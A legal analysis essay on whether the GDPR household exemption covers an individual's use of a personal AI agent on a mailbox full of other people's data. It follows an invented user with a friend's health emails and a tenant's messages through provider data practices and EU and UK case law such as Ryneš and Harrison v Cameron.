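# The household exemption and other people's data in personal AI agents

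## How a personal AI agent handles other people's messages

A personal AI agent is an AI system that reads an individual's accounts (email, calendar, messages, contacts) and uses them to search, draft, send and schedule on that person's instructions. By late 2026 this is an ordinary consumer feature. Anthropic lets every Claude user connect a Gmail account, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have equivalents. These agents mostly read other people's writing, because a mailbox holds what friends, relatives, tenants and doctors have sent to its owner. The owner alone decides to connect it.

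The main data protection law in Europe is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after it left the EU. Both give people rights over information about them and impose duties on whoever handles it. Under the household exemption, neither law covers what an individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption is hard to apply to an agent in a private mailbox, because a company runs the agent.

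### One mailbox, 1,200 people

Ana, an invented user, lives in the EU and has years of messages from about 1,200 people in her personal Gmail account. Her friend Ben has written to her about his depression and named his therapist. Ana also rents out a flat, and her tenant emails her at the same address about rent and repairs. She connects an AI agent to the account because she can no longer keep up with her mail.

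Nearly everything in that mailbox is personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable living person. This includes Ben's address, his account of his illness, the phone number in the tenant's signature, and the name of the therapist, who has never written to Ana. Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special categories of data, which include health information. A sentence that an agent writes about Ben is also personal data, even if it is wrong.

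The GDPR uses "processing" to mean practically anything a computer does with personal data, including storing, searching, summarising, forwarding and deleting it. When Ana's agent looks through Ben's emails for a dinner date, it processes Ben's data, even though Ana is thinking only of her own diary.

### Granting access

Ana signs in to Google and approves a permission screen. Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, as it stood in late November 2026, says that Claude takes on the user's own permissions, so it can reach everything she can reach in that account and nothing else. OpenAI's help page on connected Google apps describes ChatGPT's access in the same way. This limit stops Ana from using the agent to get into other people's Google accounts, but it doesn't protect the people who have written to her, since she can open all their messages. The agent hasn't retrieved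 any text yet, but it can now read messages from all 1,200 correspondents, and it has the same access to Ben's message as to a parcel notification.

Google already hosts Ana's mail, but different rules apply if she connects it to the Gemini app. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the Gemini features built into Gmail carry their own commitments, while Google may use mail that a user shares with the separate Gemini app to train and improve models. The app connects to Gmail, and so can search Ana's mailbox, only while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to Google's instructions for linking the two. That setting saves Ana's chats to her account and lets Google use them to develop its services, which includes training generative models.

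### Live search or an index

When Ana asks, an agent can look for Ben's message in the mailbox itself or in an index that the provider built beforehand. OpenAI explains in its guidance for school districts that ChatGPT makes a one-time request to the connected service when the user wants something, unless syncing is on, in which case it indexes the material in advance to make retrieval faster.

The choice between live search and an index makes a large difference to the people who write to Ana. With live search, Ben's message stays in Gmail until Ana asks a question that brings it up, and the tenant's message may never leave. An index gives the provider a processed copy of everyone's mail, including mail from people Ana never asks about.

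The consumer products tend to use live search. Anthropic says that Claude accesses a mailbox only when the user explicitly asks for something that requires it. According to an August 2026 copy of OpenAI's help page, an ordinary connection creates no personal index. OpenAI has also withdrawn the option for individuals to sync their Google apps, though administrators of business accounts can still set up an index of Google Drive. Google is less definite. It warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it that Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion of an email in Gmail. The delay suggests that Gemini uses stored material as well as the live mailbox.

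Live search can also run without a question from the user. Some ChatGPT users can set up a task that starts whenever a new message arrives, and can limit it by sender or subject line. If Ana creates one for messages with "repair" in the subject, her tenant's next complaint about the boiler goes to ChatGPT when it arrives, perhaps before Ana has seen it. Where the feature is available, ChatGPT can also use connected mail to suggest things for Ana to ask.

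### What the model receives

Suppose Ana asks her agent when Ben can come to dinner. The agent turns the question into a search, Gmail returns matching messages, and the software puts their text in the model's context, the text it works on at one time. The model then writes its answer. OpenAI says in a security paper about apps in business accounts that only the retrieved snippets go to the model, not the full file, and that it treats them like anything else in a chat.

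A search for Ben's name is as likely to return messages about his depression as any others. Anthropic says that Claude retrieves the minimum it needs, but Claude has to read Ben's emails to find the one that mentions a free evening, so it will probably process some sensitive text even when its answer contains none. Claude can also open attachments of up to about 12 MB each. Unless Ana runs a self-hosted agent with the model on her own device, all of this text goes to the provider's servers.

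Google is unusually direct in saying that Gemini processes "personal data about others" that the user has given it, for example when it summarises an email from a named contact. Google says it relies on legitimate interests for this rather than the contact's consent. This legal basis, in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, requires that the interest be lawful, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned not override it.

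People may also read the text. Google uses human reviewers, some of them from outside contractors, to judge the quality and safety of the answers in a subset of Gemini chats. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, which hides Ana's identity but does not by itself remove Ben's name from an answer about him.

### What stays behind

Once the text is in a chat, how long it is kept depends on the chat rather than the email. Anthropic stores what Claude retrieves with the conversation on its own servers, and Ana can remove it by deleting the conversation. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but Ana can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If a reviewer has seen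 a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if Ana deletes her activity.

Ben might regret his message and ask Ana to delete it. If she deletes it from her mailbox, the copy in the chat remains until she also finds and deletes the conversations that drew on it. Disconnecting the mailbox stops future access but leaves existing chats and saved memories in place, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

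In these products, memory means information that the system carries from one conversation into later ones. With ChatGPT's Memory switched on, eligible information from connected Google apps may help personalise later answers, although OpenAI says that some sources and workflows block new memories. Google goes furthest with Personal Intelligence, which links a user's Google apps and offers insights about "your relationships, and people in your world", according to Google's help page. To make Gemini drop something it learned from a connected app, the user must delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. Google says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini avoids making unprompted assumptions about health but will discuss health data if the user asks.

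A stored note that Ana's friend Ben suffers from depression would be a new record about Ben that lacks the context of the message and might outlast it. According to an August 2026 copy of Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Google's version of the feature was not yet available in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK. Google offers a Memory setting in Gemini more widely and names consent as its legal basis for it in Europe, meaning Ana's consent rather than Ben's.

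### Training on the answers

All three companies address whether they train future models on other people's mail. Anthropic says it does not train on data from the Gmail connector. But if the user has allowed training on her chats, it can train on anything she pastes from her mail and on any of Claude's responses that include specific information from the connector. OpenAI has almost the same rule for Google data, with exceptions for pasted or uploaded text, conversations the user submits as feedback, and whatever appears in ChatGPT's responses. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps app data out of training even when it appears in a conversation.

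The exception for responses can let an email's content into the training data even though the email itself is excluded. Ana connects an agent to her mail so that it will tell her what is in it. If she asks how Ben is doing and the agent replies that he started treatment in March, that sentence is a response, so it can be used for training.

Google's rules are looser. For AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, Google says it trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from a user's emails, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. If an email is short, "the summary may just be the email". The page covers a feature that was open only to US users, but PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* quotes Google's help text for Gemini, which has similar wording about summaries and excerpts. Europe has a newer limit. Ireland's data protection regulator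 announced in December 2026 that large technology companies, which it did not name, had committed not to train on private communications in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*.

*Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google changed its privacy policy in October so that information shared through Personal Intelligence could also help personalise ads. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for ads.

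### When the agent acts

Once the agent acts, Ben's words can spread beyond Ana and her provider to anyone. Claude can send, reply to and forward emails, create calendar events and manage their guest lists. By default it asks for Ana's approval before each action. In Auto mode it may proceed without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also ask before it reads information or completes an action. Gemini users can approve once, approve for a whole chat or always allow.

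Google's Gemini Tasks can make purchases, book travel and telephone businesses. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, reported on 3 December that Google was extending it from six countries to 184 more markets, but not yet to Europe. Google says that Gemini shares the information needed to finish a task with other services and third parties, and that this may include sensitive information and data from connected apps. It also warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as sharing data unexpectedly.

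Ana tells her agent to send her tenant's boiler complaint to a plumber. The agent forwards the whole thread, including an earlier message in which the tenant explained that he is at home all day because he has lost his job. The plumber now knows this and his email provider stores it, though nobody meant any harm. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns of this kind of failure, saying that an agent may misinterpret its instructions and that, at worst, users or third parties may suffer loss.

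Connected services add more recipients. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT uses an app, it may share relevant parts of the conversation with that app and, if the settings permit, existing memories as well. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, by Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, examined 5,286 custom versions of ChatGPT that pass data to outside services, and the 44,102 data fields involved. About 35% of the fields could carry sensitive or identifying information, and only 15% of the matching privacy policies disclosed this in full. The apps were gathered in 2024 and the study did not look at mail agents in particular, so its figures are a poor guide to the large companies' own Gmail connectors, but a better guide to the small services a user might link to an agent.

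### Ben's side of it

Ben doesn't know about any of this. The permission screen appeared on Ana's computer, and the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe (approvals, memory settings, deletion) belong to the account holder. A reply the agent sends from Gmail comes from Ana's address. Google accepts requests from people in the EU who object to its use of their data or want an error in Gemini's answers corrected, but to file one Ben would first have to suspect that Ana uses Gemini in particular.

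He did not agree to it either. He chose to tell Ana, and he may have accepted in a general way that email companies store email. Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person whose data are at stake, so Ana cannot give it for him. She could ask him, as he is a close friend, but she will not ask 1,200 people. Google tells Gemini users to respect others' rights and to upload only content they have permission to use, which leaves the matter to Ana. When OpenAI launched an earlier agent, *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the campaign group Privacy International, asked what happens to "your family's data" when an agent goes through someone's calendar and email.

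### Who answers to Ben

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data and carries the main duties. A processor handles the data only on a controller's behalf and instructions. If Ana ran a letting agency and paid a firm to send out its rent reminders, the agency would be the controller and the firm its processor. Her AI agent is harder to classify because she and the provider each make some of the decisions. Ana chooses to connect her mailbox and what to ask, while the provider decides how long to keep the text, whether reviewers see it and which exceptions apply to training.

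If Ben wanted to complain, he would go to a supervisory authority, the national regulator for data protection, such as the AEPD in Spain or the ICO in the UK. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Google, for example, provides Gemini through an Irish company in the European Economic Area and through its American company in the UK.

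Before a regulator could help Ben, it would have to decide whether the law applies to Ana, who connected a private mailbox for private reasons but also manages a tenancy through it. It would also have to decide whether the law applies to her provider, which has had no dealings with Ben and holds his words only because Ana asked about dinner. The household exemption might cover Ana but not the company, or it might cover her messages from Ben but not those from her tenant.

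## What the household exemption says and how it is tested

Whether the GDPR applies to Ana depends mainly on Article 2(2)(c), which exempts personal data that "a natural person" processes "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The UK GDPR has the same rule in Article 2(2)(a), with "an individual" in place of "a natural person". If Ana's use of her agent falls under this exemption, she has no duties to Ben under either law. She needs no legal basis for processing his emails, and she does not have to tell him about the agent, send him a copy of what it wrote about him or delete that text.

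The GDPR opens with numbered recitals that explain its aims. Recitals are not legal rules, but courts use them to interpret the rules, as the English High Court judge Steyn (2024) explained in *Mark Harrison v Alasdair Cameron & Anor*. Recital 18, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 18 Not applicable to personal or household activities*, covers the household exemption in three sentences. In the first, the legislators describe a purely personal or household activity as one "with no connection to a professional or commercial activity". In the second, they write that such activities "could include" correspondence, the holding of addresses, and social networking and online activity in a personal or household context. The word "could" means that an email is not exempt merely because it is an email. Under the third, the GDPR still binds controllers and processors that provide the means for personal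 processing, so an exemption for Ana would not extend to the company behind her agent.

### How the wording came about

The exemption goes back to 1990, when the European Commission proposed the first EU-wide data protection law. Earlier laws had focused on the few companies and government bodies able to process data automatically, but by 1990 people had computers and email at home. The Commission's draft exempted files that individuals kept solely for private and personal purposes, giving a personal electronic diary as an example (van de Sloot, 2023, *Home is where the heart is*). The Commission thought that private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy. It also considered household activities part of private life, which a law protecting privacy should not intrude on.

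The Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, supported the exemption but wanted the general principles of a 1981 Council of Europe convention to keep applying to private processing, to guard against misuse. The legislators did not adopt this idea. The convention had no household exemption at the time, but its modernised text, reprinted in Lawspot's *Η εξαίρεση της οικιακής ή προσωπικής δραστηριότητας* (2022), a Greek collection of texts on the subject, now has one. More successfully, the Committee objected to the word "file" because an expert system, a form of AI common at the time, could process personal data that nobody had put into a structured file. Parliament objected to the word too, and the next draft covered automatic processing of any kind. The law can therefore cover a mailbox, even though a mailbox is less structured than a register.

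The commentary in that draft, the European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), still gave the electronic diary as the example of a purely private activity. The Commission had also withdrawn a wider exemption for non-profit organisations, reasoning that people's rights would no longer be guaranteed if too many types of organisation were exempt from every obligation. Correspondence was added later than the other examples, and van de Sloot traces it to the same 1992 draft. When the Data Protection Directive became law in 1995, its recital 12 listed "correspondence and the holding of records of addresses" but no longer mentioned the diary. The reasons are hard to establish because the EU institutions mostly proposed their own wording without discussing one another's.

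The change of example from a diary to a letter helps Ana, because a letter goes to somebody outside the household and often contains news about a third person. Van de Sloot gives the example of an email to a friend about a mutual colleague's awkward behaviour. From 1995 the legislators' examples of private activity included this kind of exchange, even though the colleague has no say in it.

The argument started again when the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. A paper by the Council of the EU (2012) records that the Commission wanted to exempt only people acting "without any gainful interest", and that Belgium asked for a recital in line with *Lindqvist*, the 2003 ruling on publishing other people's data online. The Article 29 Working Party, the national regulators' joint advisory body, objected that people also make money in their private lives, such as someone selling unwanted birthday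 presents online or a child raising sponsorship for a charity run. Xanthoulis, in *Negotiating the EU Data Protection Reform*, written during the talks, argued that any single criterion would treat some people unfairly and preferred a broad article with a list of guiding factors in the recital.

Parliament's text of March 2014 dropped the condition about gain, named private sales as an example, and extended the exemption to publications that only a limited number of people could be expected to see. The Commission had replaced "purely" with "exclusively", and in June 2015 the Council, which represents the national governments, removed that word, so that any personal or household activity would have qualified. Lawspot reprints the Parliament and Council texts. The final article instead repeats the 1995 wording exactly.

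The regulators also failed to secure a change that bears on Ana's tenant. They did not want a mere "connection" with work to defeat the exemption, so they proposed to exclude only activity "in pursuit of" a professional or commercial objective. Their example was a person who works in a florist's shop and blogs about its customers and staff. The legislators kept "connection" in the recital. Van de Sloot finds the phrase redundant, since a purely personal activity cannot also be partly commercial.

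Privacy laws outside Europe contain similar exemptions with different wording. Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act does not cover information that an individual handles only for personal or domestic purposes. Australia's Privacy Act 1988 exempts individuals who handle information only for the purposes of, or in connection with, their personal, family or household affairs. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 imposes no duties on an individual acting in a personal or domestic capacity. The Australian text looks the most generous to Ana because a connection with her household affairs can bring her within the exemption, whereas under recital 18 a connection with business counts against her.

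### The test, word by word

Only human beings can use the exemption. In *Harrison v Cameron* both sides accepted that a company could not, because it is not a natural person. Ana can therefore rely on it, but her provider cannot. A landlord who lets flats through a company, however small, could not rely on it for the company's records either.

The exemption also depends on what the person is doing, whatever the data are about. Article 2(2)(c) contains no exception for special category data, so if Ana is acting privately when she reads about Ben's depression, the GDPR does not apply, just as it does not when she reads a parcel notification. But it applies even to a phone number if she uses it for business. Parliament replaced "purposes" with "activities" during the drafting of the 1995 Directive, without explanation. One plausible reason is that outsiders can observe an activity but can only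 guess at a purpose. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice before it rules, made a similar point in *Ryneš*, the 2014 case on a home security camera. The Court has not been consistent in setting purpose aside. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), which concerned notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, it counted the purpose of making data widely accessible against the exemption.

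Most disputes are about the word "purely". In the same case the Court stressed that the activity must be purely personal or household, so having a personal side is not enough. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public that the exemption covers data a person keeps solely to manage personal, family or household affairs, or for recreation, provided the person does not use the data in connection with a professional or commercial activity or make them public.

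The Court reads the exemption strictly, with good reason, because the exemption removes every duty in the GDPR at once, including the duties to keep data secure and to use them fairly. Exemptions in some older national laws had narrower effects. Section 36 of the UK's 1998 Act, which *Domestic purposes* (2017) reproduces, exempted private individuals from the data protection principles and two named parts of the Act. Some other countries left the regulator's powers of investigation in place. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party considered a lighter set of duties for individuals, such as basic security, a legal basis and some openness towards the people concerned. It saw merit in the idea but feared it would burden ordinary people and bring public authorities into their private dealings.

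English courts have given more weight to that second worry. In *Ittihadieh v 5-11 Cheyne Gardens* (2017), which Steyn summarises, the Court of Appeal considered messages about a resident of a block of flats, sent among other residents who managed it. Lord Justice Lewison said that a duty to hand over data about one's household affairs is itself an intrusion, so a court has to balance the privacy of both people. The court held the messages exempt because managing the block directly concerned the private life and household of people who lived there. It was applying the 1998 Act, whose exemption covered "personal, family or household affairs (including recreational purposes)", which sounds a little wider than the GDPR's. Steyn nevertheless treated the decision as relevant to the UK GDPR.

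### The regulators' five factors

The Article 29 Working Party tried to make the test more usable in a statement of 28 February 2013, according to SCL's *Data Protection Reform* (2013). An annex to it proposed five factors, none of them decisive, which van de Sloot sets out:

- whether the person spreads the data to an indefinite number of people, rather than to a limited group of friends, family or acquaintances;
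- whether the data are about people who have no personal or household relationship with the person posting them;
- whether the scale and frequency of the processing suggest professional or full-time activity;
- whether a number of people are acting together in a collective and organised way;
- whether the processing could harm people, including by intruding on their privacy.

The legislators did not put this list into the GDPR, but it has since served as guidance. The questions in *Personal and household activities*, which Guernsey's data protection authority (ODPA) offers to people unsure whether the exemption applies to them, closely match the five on the list.

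Ana's question about dinner fits the wording of the exemption well. She is a natural person, arranging to eat with a friend is a personal activity, and her exchange with Ben is correspondence in the ordinary sense. The search will probably also turn up Ben's illness and his therapist's name, but this need not change the result. The Court of Justice accepted in *Ryneš* that correspondence and address books remain personal even if they "incidentally" concern other people's private lives.

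The five factors are less clear-cut. Only Ana and her provider see the answer, and the provider is one known company rather than an indefinite public, even if a few reviewers may read the chat. Ben is her friend, but she has no relationship with the therapist or with many of the other people her friends have mentioned. Messages from 1,200 people are a lot for one household to process, but they accumulated through ordinary life, and this factor concerns scale that suggests professional activity. Nobody is acting with Ana in an organised way. Harm counts most against her, because a stored summary of Ben's depression could hurt him if it reached the wrong person. On balance the factors favour Ana, but they are an imperfect guide because the regulators were thinking mainly of people who post about others online, and Ana has posted nothing.

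### When software does the reading

Besides finding a single message, an agent can index a whole mailbox, summarise what each sender has written over the years, and carry those notes into later conversations. It is unsettled whether all of this is still "correspondence". The Court of Justice rulings that van de Sloot reviews deal mainly with publication, a home camera and door-to-door preaching, and none of them concerns a person going through their own mail.

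There is a good case that the exemption covers Ana's use of the agent. People have always reread and sorted their letters, and mail programs have searched and filtered messages for decades. If the exemption depends on the activity, a better tool should not remove it. The third sentence of recital 18 supports this, since it assumes that a person can use a company's service for private ends and stay exempt while the company remains bound. Even a profile of Ben has a precedent, because a private note that he is depressed and has started treatment is the sort of thing Ana might write in a diary, which the Commission used as an example in 1990 and 1992.

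Ana's privacy matters here too. If indexing took her whole mailbox outside the exemption, all 1,200 correspondents could ask her for the data she holds about them, including what other people had told her in confidence. She could withhold some of it to protect those people, but she would first have to go through her private letters to decide what to withhold, which is the intrusion Lord Justice Lewison had in mind.

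Regulators have come close to the subject once, in a 2017 opinion on a proposed e-Privacy Regulation that van de Sloot quotes in a footnote. The Article 29 Working Party thought that people should be able to request services that need to process their communications, such as keyword indexing and virtual assistants, both for private use and for their own work. This is some evidence that regulators regard such tools as a normal way to handle one's mail. But the opinion concerned what providers should be allowed to do under a different law, so it does not settle how far Article 2(2)(c) goes.

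The case against applying the exemption begins with the reasons for it. The Commission thought that private processing was unlikely to do harm, but by 2013 the Working Party doubted that this was still true, given how much data individuals could collect and spread. An agent strengthens that doubt. Ana may remember that Ben has been unwell, but her agent can gather every remark he has made about his health in ten years, put them in order and infer things he chose not to tell her. It is hard to say that this processing only "incidentally" concerns his private life, because his private life is its subject. The comparison with a diary is also weaker here, since a diary contains what its author noticed and thought worth writing down.

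Two other sources support a limit of this kind. The Advocate General in *Ryneš* would have treated activities as personal only if they do not significantly impinge on other people's personal sphere. Latvia's data protection law, in its rules on home video surveillance, excludes cases where people use technical aids to structure the information from the exemption. A profile of a correspondent is structured information in the ordinary sense. However, an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and the Latvian rule is about cameras.

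The two sides disagree about whether to look at the user's activity or at its effect on the correspondent. The wording supports looking at the activity, so searching, summarising and drafting replies should remain exempt, as these are things people do with letters. An index used only to find messages is probably exempt too, even though it includes everyone who ever wrote. The exemption is weakest when the user tells the agent to compile files on the health, money troubles or politics of everyone she knows, because this has little to do with writing to them. Even then, a court might hesitate to regulate what somebody privately records about friends. If the provider decides to build such profiles, the recital's third sentence applies and Ana's exemption does not protect the provider.

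### Work in a private mailbox

Ana's mailbox also contains her tenant's emails, which are not obviously private. *Harrison v Cameron* shows how an English court handles such a mixture. Alasdair Cameron ran a landscape gardening company that was working at the home of Mark Harrison, a property investor. In May 2022 Harrison ended the contract and told Cameron by phone that he would get a visit from "two of my friends from Manchester" if he removed any materials. Cameron recorded two of their calls on a spare phone that his children used for games. He sent the recordings to five employees, two relatives and five friends, and they eventually reached people in Harrison's industry. Harrison believed that their circulation had cost him more than £10 million by causing his attempt to buy a shopping centre to fail. He used the UK GDPR to ask who had received them.

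Cameron said the exemption covered his sharing with family and friends because he had told them as a worried father and husband. His barrister argued that the words "no connection" in recital 18 only describe activities that already pass the test and do not add a further condition. Otherwise, he said, a person who messages a spouse about an upsetting day at work would come under data protection law. Harrison's barrister answered that the whole relationship was a business one and Cameron had made the calls as a company director.

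Steyn held that the exemption did not apply because Cameron's activity was not "purely" personal. He had recorded business calls as a director, his company held the recordings, and he had wanted advice about the lost contract as well as about his family's safety. The judge accepted that the exemption must leave people free to chat with friends and family about their day at work, including by text, but thought that passing on a client's recorded data was different. Steyn still dismissed the claim against Cameron personally, because he had acted for his company throughout, which made the company the controller. Ana lets her flat in her own name and has no company that could be the controller instead.

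Letting one flat probably counts as a professional or commercial activity, though this is not certain. The legislators rejected the "gainful interest" condition, so receiving money does not settle the matter, and a one-off sale of old furniture may well be personal. Rent is different because it arrives every month under a contract. *Ittihadieh* is of limited use to Ana because the people in that case were managing the building they lived in. Withers' law firm note *How commercial are your household activities?* (2019) offers a closer comparison. It argues that a family employing a nanny has to explain to her how it uses her data, partly because the job is commercial from the nanny's side. That reasoning is doubtful after *Jehovan todistajat*, where the Court held that the activity of the person processing the data is what counts. The conclusion is easier to defend for a landlord, who lets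 the flat for the rent, than for a parent who needs childcare.

If so, Ana is a controller for her tenant's emails. She needs a legal basis for giving an agent access to them, and she must tell the tenant how she uses his data and keep it secure. The next question is whether she has the same duties to Ben because his messages are in the same account.

The argument for treating the mailbox as one unit relies on the words "purely" and "no connection". Ana gave the agent access to the whole account in one step, and when it summarises the day's mail it processes Ben's and the tenant's data together. In *Ryneš* the camera fell outside the exemption because it covered a public space "even partially". By analogy, one business thread would bring the whole mailbox under the GDPR.

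The better view is that only the thread is affected. Article 2(2)(c) exempts processing in the course of an activity, and an email account is not an activity. Steyn assessed the recording of the calls, the messages to employees and the messages to family and friends separately, rather than classifying Cameron's phone or WhatsApp account as a whole. The High Court made a similar distinction in July 2026 in *Phillips v Oloffs*, a dispute over mooring fees at a yacht club. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026), the judge held that a member's WhatsApp and Facebook activity was exempt but that his public campaign website was not. The camera in *Ryneš* is a weaker comparison, because the same recording showed the house and the street, whereas an agent can process a friend's emails without processing a tenant's.

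The whole-mailbox view would also leave very little of the exemption. Most private accounts contain something about work, such as a payslip or a message from a colleague. If one such item were enough to take the whole account outside the exemption, hardly anyone's correspondence would qualify, although correspondence is the legislators' leading example of what the exemption covers. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party could not decide whether even a list of professional contacts that nobody else sees or uses should fall outside the exemption.

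Ana cannot rely on sorting her threads into private and business, because the same message can serve both kinds of activity. Suppose the tenant moves out and she asks her agent to search her friends' emails for anyone who needs a flat. The agent is now processing Ben's private messages to let property, and the exemption probably does not cover that search. Business matters can also come up in private conversation. Ana can tell her sister about a row with the tenant, which is the sort of chat Steyn wanted to protect, but if her agent forwards the tenant's emails to her sister, that looks more like what Cameron did.

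The exemption can be harder to apply when the agent combines Ana's personal and landlord activities. A morning summary with one line about Ben and another about the boiler is easy enough to divide, and Ana's duties as a landlord would apply to the line about the boiler. A single memory that the agent uses both to plan dinners and to chase rent is much harder to divide. It would be unclear whether such a memory serves a purely personal activity, and that uncertainty would extend to what it contains about Ben. Ana could avoid most of this by moving the tenancy to a separate email account.

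## Home cameras and the collection of data about outsiders

The household exemption does not cover every non-business activity. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) refused it to a man who had put up a camera only to protect his family, because the camera also recorded people outside his home. If the same reasoning applies to an agent that gathers information about correspondents, Ana could owe duties to Ben as well as to her tenant.

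### The camera under the eaves

František Ryneš lived in the Czech town of Třebíč, where unknown people had been attacking him and his family for years. They broke his windows with catapults, sent him threatening texts and threw him into a river in 2006, according to the Czech Supreme Administrative Court's final judgment in his case (Nejvyšší správní soud, *1 As 113/2012*, 2015). He fitted security glass and a dummy camera with a floodlight, but three weeks later somebody shot through the glass. He then raised a wall by about 90 centimetres and added a heavy shutter. The attacks continued, including one while the whole family was at the dining table.

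According to the CJEU's judgment in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), Ryneš had a camera installed under the eaves of his home in October 2007. It was fixed in one position and filmed his front door, the path outside and the doorway of the building across the street. It saved video without sound to a hard disk and recorded over old footage when the disk was full. There was no monitor, so nobody could watch live, and only Ryneš had direct access to the recordings.

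Within two days someone broke another window with a catapult, and the recording led the police to two suspects. One of them asked whether the camera was legal. The Czech data protection office fined Ryneš 1,500 crowns, about €60, for recording people without their consent, failing to inform them and failing to register the camera. When he appealed, the Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether the household exemption covered him. The Czech, Italian, Polish and British governments argued that it did, while Austria disagreed.

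The CJEU agreed with Austria. The 1995 Directive, then in force, aimed at a high level of privacy protection, so the judges allowed exceptions only as far as strictly necessary. They found that the word "purely" also supported a narrow reading, and concluded that the exemption covers only processing carried out in the purely personal or household setting of the person doing it. A camera that covers a public space, even partially, is "directed outwards from the private setting of the person processing the data", so using it is not a purely personal activity. This applied to Ryneš even though his reasons were entirely private.

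Just before that conclusion, the CJEU held that individuals' correspondence and keeping of address books are purely personal or household activities, even if they "incidentally concern or may concern" other people's private lives. This is the part of the judgment that matters most to Ana. It means that the presence of other people's data cannot be enough to defeat the exemption, since an address book contains little else. The court based the point on recital 12 of the Directive, which named both activities. It did not need the point to decide a case about a camera, and did not explain when a concern with other people's lives stops being incidental.

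### What happened to Ryneš afterwards

Losing the exemption did not make the camera illegal. The CJEU pointed out that the Directive allowed courts to consider the owner's legitimate interests, such as protecting his family's property, health and lives. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court considered those interests in February 2015 and held that Ryneš had not needed anyone's consent. The court reasoned that he could not have asked everyone who might walk down the street, that the danger was real and documented, and that he had tried milder measures. A camera tilted down at his own wall would not have recorded people shooting from a distance. The door opposite led to the courtyard of a block with a café and a shop on the ground floor, rather than into somebody's home.

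Ryneš should still have registered the camera and put up a sign. A camera symbol with his name and contact details would have been enough. But the court refused to let the office punish him for these failures because the law had been so unclear. In December 2007 the office had told the police that the camera was exempt, at least until Ryneš gave a recording to Czech television. In 2011 it was still describing home cameras as a typical example of exempt processing. It closed the case in March 2015 (Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů, *Rozhodnutí*, 2015). Ana might make a similar argument if a regulator tried to fine her before anyone had settled how the exemption applies to agents.

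The Czech judges also rejected the office's view that the exemption depended on what Ryneš later did with his recordings. They read the CJEU as setting an objective standard based on the nature and manner of the processing, regardless of motive. On this reading, the camera fell outside the exemption as soon as it started recording the street, whether or not he ever showed the recordings to anyone.

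### From camera lenses to doorstep notes

*Bringing data protection home* (Woods, 2014) suggests that the ruling could reach beyond fixed cameras to private individuals' use of recording devices in public. *The Expanding Scope of the Data Protection Directive* (Butler, 2016) criticises the ruling's "spatial logic" as too broad, because it could catch many other kinds of video recording. It also finds the logic too narrow, because it seems to leave out cameras that film only the inside of a home, even though visitors may face intrusive monitoring there. An agent in Ana's mailbox resembles an indoor camera. If only the location of the data mattered, she would be exempt however closely the agent watched the people who write to her.

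In 2018 the CJEU applied the test to a case that did not involve cameras, *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat*. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on their door-to-door visits to strangers, including the strangers' religious views. In 2013 the Finnish authorities prohibited the community from collecting personal data in this way unless it followed data protection law, according to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses and data collection*. The CJEU held that the household exemption did not cover the note-taking.

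The members used the notes as a memory aid for possible later visits, but Lexgo's *CJEU further clarifies key concepts of data protection law* explains that the community organised and encouraged the preaching and divided areas among the preachers. The judges held that an activity is not purely personal if its purpose is to make data accessible to an unrestricted number of people, and that this preaching was in any case directed outwards from the members' private setting. The blog EU Law Analysis (2018) traced the second ground to earlier case law on home cameras.

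The community also relied on freedom of religion. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both holding a belief and showing it in public, and preaching is a way of showing it in public, according to extracts in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-25/17 / Judgment*. Preaching therefore "extends beyond the private sphere" of the preacher, in the words of the ruling quoted by Courthouse News, and its protection as a fundamental right does not make it a household activity.

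Under this ruling, a person can fail the outward test without pointing a device at anything, which makes the test more relevant to agents. A preacher who knocks on a stranger's door and writes down what was said is going outside private life to collect information, and an agent's memory is also a set of notes for later use. Yet the test cannot cover every contact with another person, since a letter also leaves the writer's home and the CJEU treats correspondence as private. The better explanation is that the preachers went to strangers who had not approached them, as part of an organised campaign. None of this applies when Ana reads what Ben sent her.

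### The regulators' examples

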